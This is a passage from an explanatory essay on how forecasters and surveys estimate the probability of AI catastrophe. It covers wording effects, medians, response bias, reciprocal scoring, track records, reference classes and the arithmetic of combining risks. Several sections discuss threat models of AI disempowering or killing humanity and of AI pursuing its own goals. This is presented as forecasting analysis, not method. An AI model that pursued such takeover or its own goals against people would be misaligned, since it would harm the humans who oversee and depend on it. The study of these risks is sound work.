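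The researchers suspected that people were just copying the scale of the examples, so they tried again without the lowest ones. Several people chose the lowest number on whatever list they got. Karger thought these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low, without estimating a specific probability.

The new wording greatly changed the probabilities respondents gave, but AI's share of the total risk rose only from 40% (2% out of 5%) to 50%. That is a reason to give more weight to LEAP's figures for shares. The institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

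### Why small probabilities behave this way

People see percentages in weather reports and election forecasts, where most lie between about 5% and 95%. They see odds like "one in a million" in connection with lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who thinks AI could conceivably kill everyone, but almost certainly won't, has to answer on whichever scale the question uses. On a percentage scale, she says 1% or 2%, because zero would mean it is impossible and 1% is the smallest whole number above zero. She is like forecaster G in Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, who gives 1% to everything less likely than that.

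Rounding can't be the full explanation, because some people consider quite large percentages small. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%.

Example odds give people a sense of scale, but they also hint at the sort of answer the researcher expects. When Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate because she supposed that deadly stings were slightly more common than deadly lightning. The same example had helped to lower the public's estimates of the chance of extinction.

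Karger's experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately. One group could see tiny probabilities written as percentages, and another could see ordinary ones, such as a coin toss, written as odds. That would be easy to run, and the result would matter for every survey in this section.

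Experts may be harder to influence than the public. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey of AI researchers, Grace doubts that their 5% really stands for a tiny probability. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and those answers would need explaining too. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than the rest, although they had presumably already come across other small risks. Grace adds that the huge effect on the public's answers has appeared in only one study.

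These are good arguments against rounding. They are weaker against Khan's way of using numbers, in which 5% or 15% simply means a low risk. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, also guessed that the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to changes in wording than the public, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that the participants could be less vulnerable than the public and still be strongly affected. If new wording lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand, 0.38% would become about one in 260,000, and the drop would still be far smaller than the public's.

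There is some evidence that experts and superforecasters can give estimates below 1% when they want to. LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, and the tournament's superforecasters gave one in a million for AI causing extinction by 2030. As of 2024, nobody had repeated the wording experiment on either group. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment on questions with known answers, such as rare causes of death, so that researchers could see which wording produces the most accurate estimates. Early results suggested that some ways of asking were better than others. The wording that works best for rare causes of death might not be the best for extinction, but it would be a more sensible default than the one people happen to use now.

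Another approach is to ask people for choices instead of probabilities. The tournament's organisers had participants divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the various risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, though their probabilities of extinction caused by AI differed by a factor of eight.

### What a median hides

All the headline figures so far are medians, the answer of the person in the middle. Researchers like medians because a few extreme answers can't easily distort them, but a median reveals very little about a group whose answers are as spread out as these. Few superforecasters gave an estimate of extinction by AI by 2100 close to their median of 0.38%, and the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, leaving aside those who said zero.

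Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 51 people in a group of 100 put the risk at 0.1% and the other 49 put it at 30%. The median is 0.1%. If two people in the first camp switch to 30%, the median becomes 30%, while the mean rises only from 14.8% to 15.3%. Nobody in the group gave an estimate near the mean, and a reader who saw only the median couldn't tell that the group was split.

The survey of AI researchers shows the same problem in real data. Between 2022 and 2023 the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, as it had been in 2016. But the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Someone who followed only the median would have concluded that nothing had changed. (How best to merge different people's estimates into one is a separate problem with its own mathematics.)

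A median of single numbers also hides how unsure each person is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and the other half from disagreement between experts.

### Who answers

Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% of them answered. If researchers who were worried about AI were more likely to answer, the survey's median estimate of a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment could be too high.

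The survey team took some care to limit selection bias. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and respondents received $50. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The best check was to look at respondents who had thought about that impact only "a little" or "very little". Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

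This makes it very unlikely that a motivated minority produced the headline figure. But if people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, perhaps 5% is what people say when they think something is unlikely and don't feel able to rule it out. The survey can't distinguish that from a real estimate that most researchers happen to share.

Other differences in who responded were smaller. Women were two-thirds as likely to answer as the average researcher and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, and they gave higher medians for extinction, so their lower response rate made the results slightly more optimistic.

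A more serious problem is that the tournament required months of work, and 51% of the experts who started dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI as one of the world's most serious problems. So the 3% is the view of a small group of AI experts who were willing to spend a summer debating global catastrophe, and other AI experts might well disagree. The wider survey of researchers gave a similar figure of about 5%, but it asked about a broader event, and most versions of the question had no deadline.

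### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Ordinary scoring doesn't suit questions about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) attributes this to slow feedback and the difficulty of finding earlier events that can stand in for the long-run outcome. The tournament scored its short-range questions normally and used reciprocal scoring for the long-range ones, which gave a bonus to the participants who came closest to predicting the others' answers.

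Suppose two groups of forecasters can't communicate, and each has to guess the other's median probability of a war. If both groups are competent and trying hard, each group's best strategy is to study the evidence and estimate the true probability, because the other group will be doing the same. Organisers can pay forecasters for accurate guesses within weeks, without waiting to see whether a war happens.

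Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers works less well when a forecaster expects the others to be wrong. An expert who believes AI extinction has a 20% chance, and knows that superforecasters tend to say about 0.4%, earns the most by predicting 0.4% for them. Her prediction shows that she understands the superforecasters but gives no information about AI. The tournament also let the groups talk to each other, so a participant could learn what the others thought by reading their comments, without working out the risk.

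The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This is some evidence for the lower numbers, since people who predict others well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. But the pattern could also arise because most people assume that others think roughly as they do. When most of a group gives low answers and a minority gives very high ones, the people with low answers will predict the group's median better simply by assuming that everyone agrees with them.

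Reciprocal scoring can therefore provide the financial incentive, and some of the discipline, that a distant outcome can't, but it doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. If that list pulled everyone's answers towards 5%, participants who allowed for the pull would have predicted each other better. Similarly, if asking for odds instead of percentages had lowered every estimate a thousandfold, the forecasters could have predicted one another just as well and collected the same bonuses.

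## Track records and historical comparisons

Reciprocal scoring can only compare forecasters with one another, so checking whether a whole group is wrong requires waiting for events. The questions about catastrophe have not resolved yet, but many of the short-range questions that the same people answered have.

### How short-range AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

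| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the true outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, lies behind all four results, so the ratios can't be multiplied as if the questions were independent, which would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The evidence is probably closer to a single factor of two to four.

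Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI.

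Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests how forecasters could get into the habit of expecting slow change. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for questions that resolve within months, so successful short-range forecasters learn it, and they may not notice when it stops working. This is consistent with the tournament, where individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because so many questions were about slow-moving things.

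An earlier contest had produced the same ranking. Sarma and colleagues describe how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected and tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. His own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. They still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved.

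In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including some he had made as a member of the LEAP panel. His forecasts for the two tests in this table were higher than most of the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
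| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in skilled human time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

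Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Carlsmith's reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote and that many readers found extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

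Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and most of them depend on the same trend, so the table has fewer independent misses than rows. Other people did well over the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey that asked people to predict results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd's forecasters were also right on an important point, that AI would have little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

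Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had forecast six years earlier and found the timing of the forecasts about right overall. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Forecasters who corrected for that apparent bias would have done worse in the following years.

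A safer lesson is that people's ranges are too narrow. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. One question asked what percentage of contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, so a range of 0 to 100 was certain to contain the answer. But the ranges people gave overlapped so little that at most half of them could contain it.

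### Test scores and laboratory benches

A forecast of catastrophe also depends on how much harm a given ability would do. Biosecurity researchers have tested forecasts of both.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. The institute and the company SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that AI had reached that level by April 2025.

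By the experts' own conditional forecast, the risk should then have been about five times higher. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters a nearly identical question some months later, the median was 0.3% again. The groups were different, and some members of the second may not have known about the test or may have assumed that safeguards would work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that forecasters' estimates will change as much after an event as conditional forecasts imply.

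Parry and colleagues' main question was about a randomised trial in which the organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory work of the kind needed to rebuild a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models. The table compares the share who completed all three core tasks with the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
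|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters had expected too much from AI, and the superforecasters came closest. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it can't show what a novice could do with today's models. But it shows that an AI system that matches virologists on a written test can still be of little use to a beginner in the lab. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

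### Does a mistake about speed imply a mistake about danger?

Someone who underestimated the pace of AI has a reason to raise her probability of catastrophe, and the LEAP panel's figures give an idea of how much. With a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, the panel's median answers implied a risk of roughly 4% to 8% by 2100. If the panel became certain of rapid progress, the figure would be 10%. Fully correcting the mistake about speed would therefore multiply the estimate by between 1.3 and 2.6, which is far less than the factor of more than 100 that separated the worried and sceptical groups of 2023.

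Most of that gap comes from disagreement about what powerful AI will do once it exists, and no resolved question directly tests that. The institute checked whether the tournament's more accurate forecasters held different views on the long-range risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. But the forecasters' scores were close together and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the check could easily have missed a real link.

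The results weaken one common reason for preferring the lower estimates. Before these questions resolved, Narayanan and Kapoor said in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that anyone relying on the tournament's numbers should use the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', citing past research in which domain experts had performed worse. Since then, the superforecasters have done worse than the experts on AI test scores and better on the laboratory trial, so neither group's record justifies trusting its AI forecasts in general. The 2030 questions may help a little, since the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

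### Choosing the comparison

If forecasters' records can't settle the matter, they may be able to take a starting estimate, or prior, from history and then adjust it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected the reference classes people propose for AI that surpasses humans and calculated how often each led to disaster over a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What counts as the disaster | Range | Weighted average |
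|---|---|---|---|
| A much more capable species appears | Other species die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Humanity dies out | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products, such as cars and medicines | A serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | One system kills everyone | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and supernovas | Humanity dies out | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

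The average for species is more than a thousand times the average for asteroids and similar hazards. Different ways of combining the classes gave priors for human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Each class is a flawed comparison for AI, because animals may die out for reasons that have no parallel in AI, asteroids don't plan, and recalled cars are very different from machines that pursue their own goals.

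The choices inside a class matter too. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate for inventions depends on the assumption Freitas-Groff starts from and on the number of harmless cases. With the starting assumption used here, after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Counting seven inventions gives a risk of 6.25% and counting 81 gives 0.61%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. Someone who treats all weapons as one invention will therefore get a higher risk from the same history than someone who counts gunpowder, dynamite and nerve gas separately.

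Freitas-Groff also asked what share of the resources people now control might pass to AI, and got answers from 5% to 60%. These figures are far higher than those for extinction, so a forecaster whose definition of catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment should start from a higher prior. Freitas-Groff says the whole exercise is rough. One of the averages for resources is lower than the smallest figure in its class, which is impossible for a weighted average.

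Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that the range is still informative. Most of the reference classes don't support odds of doom above 50%, but they don't make the danger negligible either. The exercise also shows that anyone who gives a high number has to rely on the comparison with animals.

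Sceptics often prefer to compare forecasts of AI catastrophe with failed predictions of doom, a class missing from the table. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the AI pessimists' predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". That is hard to reconcile with Todd's scores on the speed of AI, though Mock also complains that the pessimists misjudged how politicians would behave. Dan Luu's review of futurists, which Sempere quotes, is better evidence. Luu found that people who forced every question into one big idea had poor records, whether the idea was a coming environmental doomsday or economic growth that would soon bring almost infinite wealth. The better forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes.

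Failed prophecies are nearly useless as a base rate for extinction. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the list of past predictions contains no successes whether past dangers were small or large. Some warnings also fail because people act on them, which Sempere calls the prevention paradox.

### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose one forecaster says that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and another says 0.1%. The probability of fifty years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, under the first forecast and 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, under the second. Fifty such years are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the second forecast. Someone who initially thought the forecasts equally likely to be right should then be 61% confident in the second. It would take about 77 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of two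 to one in favor of the second forecast, and about 331 to reach 20 to one.

The usual scores work even worse. In every year without a catastrophe, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.000001 against 0.0001, and so appears more skilful. If a catastrophe does come, the second forecaster scores 0.998 that year and the first 0.980, a difference about as large as the second's total advantage over 180 quiet years. Sempere makes the same point about a pandemic with a 2% chance each year, which would take 50 years to arrive on average. Until then, people who said the chance was roughly zero would have the better record.

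A hundred separate, comparable cases would cut the 331 years to just over three, but humanity is only one case. Researchers could instead score forecasts of smaller AI disasters, though they would have to guess how small disasters relate to large ones.

There is little evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts on other subjects are. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 view that nobody can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. A 2023 study of slow-moving political trends found that experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. But a low score doesn't by itself show skill. If 8% of the events on a list happen, a person who gives every event an 8% chance will score 0.074 without knowing anything about the individual events.

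### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from these difficulties against using the estimates in policy. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past frequencies, by deducing the probability from a model they both trust, or by offering her own judgment and asking the sceptic to trust her record.

They find no reference class close enough to estimate the probability from past frequencies, and the width of Freitas-Groff's range gives them some support. For deduction, the closest thing AI has to the physics of asteroids is an estimate of how much computation a human-level system needs. That estimate relies on guesses about the brain and has no bearing on whether people would lose control. The remaining method is judgment, but they point out that a forecaster with a good record on elections would not convince anyone that aliens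 will land next year. Nor were they reassured by the tournament participants' written reasons, which included speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI system cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

They conclude, partly on democratic grounds, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "a forecaster said 3%" is not one. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models openly, which would burden particular companies and researchers. They don't object to private use of the forecasts, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters' skill can be measured.

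The strongest reply is that a government can't opt out. As Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) puts it, anyone who makes a decision is already forecasting implicitly. Take a made-up rule that costs $100 billion and would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, where a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The rule breaks even when the probability is 1%, because

10% × 1% × $100 trillion = $100 billion

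A government that weighs costs in this way and rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were below 1%, even if it has never estimated it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people. This principle is defensible for governments, but it favours the side that opposes restrictions. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high too.

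The reply does not make any particular estimate more trustworthy, though. A government using the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would reject the $100 billion rule, while one using the AI experts' 3% would accept it, and the track records don't show which group to follow. If the rule cost $1 billion, it would break even at 0.01%, so the government would accept it using either median. If it cost more than $10 trillion, it would not be worth having even if catastrophe were certain. A government needs to know which group is right only for policies between these extremes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for those policies.

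The calculation also needs an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't include. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then add the effect of trying. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them. Researchers can still ask about the effect of a specific measure. The biosecurity experts estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

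## The mathematics of making one forecaster's judgments consistent

A forecaster who has found every proposition that matters, and has a sensible probability for each, can still combine them in a way that contradicts her own judgments. The combined probability depends on how the propositions affect one another, which people usually think about much less than each proposition alone.

### How many numbers a complete forecast needs

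Two propositions can turn out in four ways, since each can be true or false. A joint distribution gives a probability to each of these combinations. The four probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the forecaster needs to supply only three of them. Every further proposition doubles the number of combinations, so for 20 propositions she would have to supply 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, probabilities. At one a minute for eight hours a day, that would take her about six years.

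With a joint distribution, she could answer any question about the propositions' probabilities, including conditional ones. Carlsmith needed just six probabilities because he asked only whether all six of his premises would come true. They aren't enough to work out, for example, how likely trillion-dollar failures are if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

She can avoid most of the work by assuming that each proposition depends directly on only a few others, as in a Bayesian network. If each depends on at most three others, it needs at most eight probabilities, so 20 propositions need fewer than 160, which she could supply in an afternoon.

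Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities she has to estimate, but each omission is also a judgment. If she draws no arrow from "two major powers are at war" to "AI companies follow safety rules", she will never have to consider how a war might affect whether companies follow the rules.

### Limits when nobody knows how the risks depend on one another

If a forecaster has a probability for each proposition but doesn't know how they depend on one another, she can still work out limits on the chance that both or at least one are true. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, with proposition A true in 70 of them and B true in 60. Since 70 and 60 add up to 130, both must be true in at least 30 futures, and they can't both be true in more than 60. So the chance of both is between 30% and 60%, and the chance of at least one is between 70% and 100%. If A and B are independent, these chances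 are 42% and 88%.

For any number of propositions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the limits are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all of them) ≤ the smallest p

the largest p ≤ P(at least one of them) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

These limits are part of what coherence requires. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, call a set of probabilities coherent if a single joint distribution could produce all of them. Someone who puts 70% on a warm day, 60% on a rainy day and 20% on a day that is both has incoherent probabilities, because the chance of a warm or rainy day would have to be 70 + 60 − 20 = 110%.

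These limits apply to probabilities that aren't conditional on the other propositions. Carlsmith's are conditional, so multiplying them gives a single answer instead of a range. But most lists of AI risks don't give conditional probabilities, so the range can be very wide.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a University of Queensland study, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about.

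On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes new measures against them. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power.

The finding of "at least 10% for each of 18 risks" is compatible with any chance from 10% to 100% that at least one catastrophe happens. If each risk has a 10% chance and all 18 catastrophes would happen in the same ten futures out of 100, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they overlap as little as possible, they cover all 100 futures, because 18 × 10 is 180, and the chance is 100%. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Using the highest average raises the lower limit to 21.5%, which is still far below the 85% for independent risks.

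Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap. They note that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Some categories, such as competition between AI developers and the failure of governance, are largely reasons why the other disasters might happen. One catastrophe could therefore count under four or five headings, which brings the answer closer to the lower limit.

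A shared cause has a similar effect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance that governments and companies handle AI badly. If they do, each of the 18 catastrophes has a 40% chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Each catastrophe still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now about 49%.

Even a correct calculation from the panel's averages might not match what any expert believes, because the experts rated only the risks they knew about. For example, 120 people qualified to rate dangerous capabilities, but 80 qualified to rate the concentration of power. The simplest remedy would be to also ask each expert for the chance that at least one catastrophe on the list happens.

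The scale's categories also did not cover every outcome, even though the percentages added up to 100. Severe financial loss ended at $10 billion and catastrophic loss began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct category for it.

### Six steps at 50%

A chain of steps has the same problem as a list of risks. If a catastrophe needs six steps and each has a 50% chance, multiplying gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But few people are sure that a step's probability is exactly 50%. A forecaster might think it is 10% if the world's institutions are competent and 90% if they aren't, and have no idea which is true. This uncertainty about a probability is called meta-uncertainty.

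The table compares three forecasters who all give each step 50% on average.

| What the forecaster believes | Mean chance of all six steps | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is exactly 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Each step is 10% or 90%, independently of the others | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| All six steps are 10% or all six are 90% | 26.6% | No single middle value: 0.0001% or 53% |

In the last row the mean is (0.1⁶ + 0.9⁶) / 2, which is 17 times higher than 1.6%. For two steps with uncertain probabilities x and y, the general rule is

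E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x,y)

where E means the average and the covariance, cov, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. If each step is 10% or 90%, the product of their averages is 25%. When the two always match, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean rises to 41%. When one is always high while the other is low, the covariance is −0.16 and the mean falls to 9%.

A forecaster who fully supposes that the earlier steps have happened will allow for a shared cause without using this formula. She gives the first step a 50% chance. If it happens, she should be 90% sure that every step has a 90% chance, so she gives the second step 82%, the third 89% and the rest about 90%. Multiplying these gives 26.6%. The earlier correction to Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment, which used competent and incompetent worlds, works in the same way.

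Independent uncertainty leaves the mean at 1.6% but lowers the median. A step at 10% makes the whole product nine times smaller than a step at 90% would, and no other step can make up for it because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the second row of the table, the true chance is below 1.6% in 89% of cases. The mean stays at 1.6% because the other 11% of cases include much higher values, up to 53%.

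### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses this effect to argue that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, once such AI exists, is about 1.6%, and that we more probably than not live in a world where it is below 3%. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that had put the risk at 15%.

The essay reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, with two main changes. They assumed that very capable AI had already arrived, and separated out catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%, while the average answer to a direct question about the total probability was 23.2%.

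The author then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no signs of alien civilisations when there should be many. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplied the six answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives very low probabilities far more influence than an ordinary average does.

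The essay's results show why 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50%, or 2.5%. Adding the contributions of all the worlds, as the law of total probability requires, gives the ordinary mean of the 5,000 results, which was about 9.7%.

That mean can be found without the simulation. Because the computer drew each step independently, the covariances are zero, and multiplying the ordinary averages of the six answers gives nearly the same figure. The 18.7% is higher because it comes from multiplying geometric means of odds, which were higher than the ordinary averages at this stage. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average. Extreme answers also have a large effect, since leaving them out at each step raised the 1.6% to about 7%.

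Drawing the answers independently is also questionable. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think that people would struggle to regain control, and mixing answers from different respondents removes that correlation. With 42 respondents and six steps, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations of answers, only 42 of which came from a single person. The author admits the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

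The method suits the Fermi paradox better. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain ten billion civilisations or only ours. The average is about five billion, even though we may well be alone, so the average is a bad guide to whether any others exist. With AI, the quantity that varies is already the probability of catastrophe, so its average is the probability we want.

The effect on the median also depends on whether catastrophe or survival needs every step to happen. Nate Soares thinks survival needs many things to go right. Suppose it needs six, each with a chance of either 10% or 90%, equally likely and independent of the others. The median chance of survival is then 0.07%, so the median chance of catastrophe is 99.93%, while the mean is 98.4%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore makes AI look more dangerous here, whereas in the essay it made AI look safer.

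The essay's focus on distributions is still reasonable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, observes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk still usually express uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios, without an explicit probability model. The essay did quantify its uncertainty, and its author thought the spread of results mattered more than the 1.6%.

### Which number a decision needs

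A forecaster who has to decide now, without learning anything more, should use the arithmetic mean of her probabilities. Suppose one bag has 2 red balls in 100 and another has 58. A coin toss chooses the bag, so the chance of drawing a red ball is 30%. A ticket that pays $100 for a red ball is worth $30 on average, so she should buy it for $20. If she used the geometric mean of the odds instead, she would put the chance at about 14%, refuse the ticket, and miss out on about $1,000 over 100 rounds.

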